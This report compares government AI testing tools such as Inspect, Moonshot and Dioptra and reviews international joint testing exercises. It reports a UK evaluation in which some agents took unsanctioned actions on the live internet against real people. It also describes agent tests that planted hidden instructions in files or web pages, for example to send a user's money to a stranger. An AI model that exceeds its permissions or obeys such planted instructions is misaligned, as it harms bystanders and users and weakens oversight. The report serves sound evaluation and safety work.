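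IMDA released a second kit, for agents, on 14 October 2026. Chee reported that testers who follow it check whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there. They look at the tools it used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made, whether it kept to its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The kit seems to be mainly a guide, although news reports called it a toolkit. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that begins with identifying risks and designing tests.

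Moonshot appears to implement very little of the agent kit. Its documentation lists no cookbook for agents, and IMDA describes the first tests in the pipeline version as meant for question-and-answer applications. That version includes "red teaming agents", but these attack the application being tested. A company could connect its agent to Moonshot as an endpoint and grade the final answers, which would cover the outcome. To check how the agent reached those answers, testers need a record of its tool calls and the data it opened. Inspect logs this routinely, so a company following Singapore's agent kit may find Inspect more useful for that part of the work.

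### What the operator has to decide

Whichever tool they use, testers have to choose relevant tests and a competent judge, send enough prompts, and decide what result is good enough. When testing agents, they also have to decide what the agent can reach, because a mistake there can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them access to the open internet to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

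The agents behaved this way in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a tester who did ten trial runs first would have had more than a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers therefore can't rely on a few uneventful trials and need safeguards that work during every run.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how the institute designs its evaluations and their environments. The institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

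Since 14 October, Inspect's Docker sandboxes (the standard container type) have by default blocked any set-up that would let an agent write to folders on the tester's own machine, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026). Testers can switch this restriction off. Releases later in October improved support for monitors that watch an agent during a run. These changes may be unrelated to the July incident.

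## Are the tools converging? Joint tests and adoption

Specialists who test advanced models and agents are increasingly choosing Inspect. They include staff at NIST, which makes Dioptra. Moonshot's main international use has been in joint tests led by Singapore. AI Verify's toolkit and Dioptra mostly do other jobs, so they hardly compete to become the common tool for testing language models.

The best evidence on whether different tools produce comparable results comes from three joint exercises run by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of national AI institutes formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

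### The November 2024 pilot

Just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used both Moonshot and Inspect, partly to start a discussion about making the two work together. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that the aim was to learn how to test jointly, and that the institutes accepted that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

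| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 (reading), F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had extracted final answers from the replies in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning.

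Either difference can easily lower a model's score. If the answer key says 18 and the model writes "She pays $18.00", a strict scorer might mark that wrong. If the length limit is too low, the reply may end before the model reaches its answer. These are choices about how to set up a test, and the pilot gives no reason to attribute the gap to Moonshot or Inspect.

If the institutes used all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, Singapore's correction changed its score by about 83 questions, and the remaining gap between the UK and the US is about 21 questions. That gap wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model, but if a regulator had set a pass mark of 95%, the model would have passed in Singapore and the US and failed in the UK.

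The SQuAD 2.0 results differ for another reason. This benchmark includes questions that the given passage can't answer, so it also tests whether a model makes things up. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the reply is in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer is in the reply). If the reference answer is "Paris" and the reply is "city of Paris", recall is perfect but precision is one third, and the F1 score is 50%. A prompt that produces shorter replies can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

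The institutes varied their prompts on purpose to see how much it mattered. The American team spent extra time optimising its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. Neither figure is an error; the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what the model can do with some help. The institutes therefore reported a range of results for different prompts, which is more informative than picking one of the three.

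Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### The February 2025 exercise

The network split its next exercise by subject. Singapore and Japan led tests of whether models' safeguards work in different languages, and the UK led tests of their hacking ability.

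Singapore ran the language tests on Moonshot, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Each full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Native speakers at the institutes then checked the replies and the LLM judge's verdicts. The datasets and metrics went into Moonshot afterwards for anyone to reuse.

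The UK ran the hacking tests on Inspect. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and on a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts. The model attempted each item ten times, with Cybench in both English and Korean, which produced 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French benchmark. Other institutes then studied the logs with Inspect's viewer.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) concluded that using Inspect "sped up review time" compared with the pilot. That's plausible, since reviewers had only one log format to learn. But this time the institutes also agreed on their prompts beforehand, and the UK ran both benchmarks itself, so there were no differing scores to reconcile. The exercise can't show how much of the time saved was due to Inspect.

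### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise, run in 2025, moved on to agents. Its full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and again ran them on Moonshot. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

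Two models acted as agents. The larger passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller about 23%. An agent could fail an innocent task without behaving dangerously, by refusing to help or by using its tools incorrectly, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in execution failures.

Two other models judged whether the agent had passed, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. One model's verdicts differed from the humans' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. On a set of 156 tasks, that would be 23 to 64 disputed verdicts per model.

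The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as innocent. They also tended to pass agents that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, although humans counted this as partial compliance. In Mandarin Chinese, though, both judges were stricter than the humans.

A lenient judge can greatly inflate the reported pass rate. Suppose an agent really passes 70 of the 156 tasks, or 45%, and the judge also passes 30 that it should have failed. The reported pass rate is then 64%, even though the judge's verdicts differ from human ones on only 19% of tasks. Moving the test from Moonshot to Inspect wouldn't help if the tester kept the same judge and instructions.

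The human verdicts weren't perfect either, because reviewers disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two careful people would probably also disagree about some of the judges' "errors".

The UK-led part of the exercise, on hacking, almost certainly ran on Inspect. Seah and colleagues mention code that converts models' output into "standardised Inspect concepts", which would be of little use in another framework. The agents also had a command-line tool called bash_session, which is also the name of a tool in Inspect.

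The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia used the same basic set-up to run two models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 coding tasks. Each then varied different settings. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect of anything they tested. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. One model also did worse at higher temperatures, which make output more random.

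Doubling the token limit barely raised one model's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had hit the original limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. It was using up its tokens on approaches that didn't work. In the 2024 pilot, however, the length limit had lowered the model's score on questions it could answer, so testers need to read transcripts to tell which problem they have.

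The results also depended heavily on chance. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model both succeeded and failed on 45 tasks, and the other on 39. Two institutes that each ran one of these tasks once could easily have reported opposite results, even with the same tool and settings.

The US wasn't among the listed participants, but the exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, which NIST shares on GitHub. Institutes can therefore build on each other's tests without joining the same project.

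Since the pilot, the network has largely used Moonshot for tests that Singapore leads and Inspect for tests of hacking. This avoids the work of reconciling two tools, but the later exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether Moonshot and Inspect would give the same result on the same test.

### Who has adopted Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all new tests in Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks as less control over design, a longer wait for features it wanted, and perhaps weeks of work to move its old tests. It judged that the benefit of sharing the work of building secure sandboxes and other common features outweighed these drawbacks.

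The UK AI Security Institute slightly misrepresents this decision in its own publicity. It cites Apollo as switching because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves", but Apollo was referring to features it expected Inspect to add. Apollo's decision rested partly on confidence in the Inspect team, whose quick replies had impressed it during the trial.

METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, contributes code to Inspect and built its cloud testing platform on it. A METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The UK institute says other government institutions use Inspect but does not name them.

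CAISI is one such institution. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, using Inspect's built-in agent for the agent tests (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and Dioptra both belong to NIST, but Dioptra has no comparable ready-made agent, so the choice was hardly a rejection of Dioptra. It does suggest that CAISI saw no need for an American equivalent of Inspect.

CAISI used Inspect, but notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the gap is probably due to differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the agent's design and the token budget.

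Inspect has users in China too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) evaluated 18 models mainly with OpenCompass, an open-source Chinese framework, which it used for coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. It describes Inspect as particularly suitable for agents, and presumably used it for the agent benchmarks.

These adopters all test models or agents and publish their methods. A bank that checks its chatbot with Moonshot, or a government buyer that uses Dioptra before signing a contract, has little reason to announce it. Published accounts therefore probably overstate Inspect's lead over the other tools, but its lead among specialist evaluators looks real.

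### Activity in the code repositories

GitHub figures point the same way. A star is a user's bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of the code.

| Tool | Date of count | Stars | Forks | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | August 2025 | 1,281 | 286 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Inspect | June 2026 | 2,170 | 550 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Dioptra | August 2025 | 260 | 46 | NIST |
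| Moonshot | February 2026 | 308 | 59 | AI Verify Foundation |

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect had about five times as many stars as NIST's Dioptra. Inspect's forks then nearly doubled in ten months. By June 2026 Inspect had 6,128 commits (saved changes to the code), compared with 1,019 for Dioptra in May, although Dioptra is the older project.

Inspect also has the most frequent releases. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) dates from 20 May, and the project has since passed version 0.3.270. Dioptra has stayed at version 1.1.0 since May, though NIST says development is continuing. Moonshot was at version 0.7.6 in February, when its developers were still uploading changes. The AI Verify toolkit's releases, such as version 2.0, aren't enough to show how active the project is now.

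GitHub stars and contributor counts are weak measures of use. Starring a project takes one click, and someone who does it may never run the software. A compliance officer who opens Moonshot in a browser may not have a GitHub account, while a programmer who uses Inspect every day almost certainly does. One installation may also serve a whole institute. Someone who corrects a typo adds as much to the contributor count as someone who works on the tool for a year, and the counts are biased towards tools whose users can program.

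Organised recruitment can also raise contributor numbers. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who ran Inspect Evals, put volunteers into five-week groups, each with a project manager and five to ten engineers, to turn published benchmarks into Inspect tasks (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025). This is a good way to build a library, but it makes the number of contributors a poor guide to how many people chose the tool for their own work.

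### The arguments for one standard

In 2024, RAND Europe, a research institute, counted over 230 tools for trustworthy AI in the UK and the US. *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* treated this as a sign of possible fragmentation and recommended interoperable tools and a common vocabulary. The count alone doesn't establish fragmentation, because it included methods and practices as well as software, and many of the 230 could coexist without conflict. RAND also found that few of the tools had been formally assessed, which is more worrying because it leaves users with little basis for choosing among them.

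UK AISI made a similar complaint when it launched Inspect Evals in 2024, listing the lack of shared standards of measurement among evaluators' problems. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into its partners' frameworks, and hoped the field would converge on Inspect as the default for sharing tests. Organisations could still use something else internally.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Inspect could become the industry standard for public bodies, nonprofits, testing firms and AI labs if the British government kept supporting it. New testing firms would then have lower costs, and British ones would have a particular advantage because they could recruit people who already knew Inspect and work with the team that develops it. That advantage is a good argument for British ministers to keep supporting Inspect, but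 it also gives Singapore and the US a reason to keep some expertise of their own.

Abbas and colleagues are concerned that organisations use computing power to reproduce results that others already have. A shared database of trusted logs could prevent much of this, but it would need to record exactly how each test ran. When the maintainers compared their own versions of benchmarks with the published results, they often found gaps of more than 5%, commonly because the original researchers hadn't published settings such as the temperature. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presents joint work on this problem by the UK institute and the EvalEval Coalition.

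### The case for several tools

None of these commentators compares all four government tools. RAND writes about tools in general, and the others write about Inspect or its library, so any implications for Moonshot, AI Verify and Dioptra are inferences.

The most obvious reason to keep several tools is that they have different users. A compliance officer who needs a report on a credit model would gain nothing if every institute adopted Inspect. Convergence would help mainly in tests of language models, where the tools overlap, and even there a common format for tests and logs might bring most of the benefit. With one, Moonshot could keep its web interface and grades, and researchers elsewhere could study its results in their own software.

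A second concern is dependence on one government. This is also an inference, since none of these authors raises it as an objection to Inspect. Political relations between the institutes can change quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a news report that in September 2026 the White House asked AI labs to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The UK got its access back after 17 days. That dispute was about models, not software, and Inspect's licence would let any country maintain its own copy if Britain lost interest or took the project in an unwelcome direction, but the country would need engineers who knew the code well enough.

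The argument that shared tools spread errors has more support in the literature. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could become a single point of failure, spread mistakes to everyone who uses it and create "evaluation monocultures" that overlook important abilities. They were writing about collections of tests, but a fault in a shared framework could spread in the same way.

The GSM8K result shows why independent checks are useful. If only Singapore had run the benchmark and put 89.9% into a shared database, the other institutes might have saved their computing power and accepted a score that was 6 points too low. A second and third team exposed the problem by running the same test. They could have done that using the same tool, so the pilot is stronger evidence for repeating tests than for having separate software. Separate software becomes valuable when the framework itself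 is faulty, because every team using it could get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.
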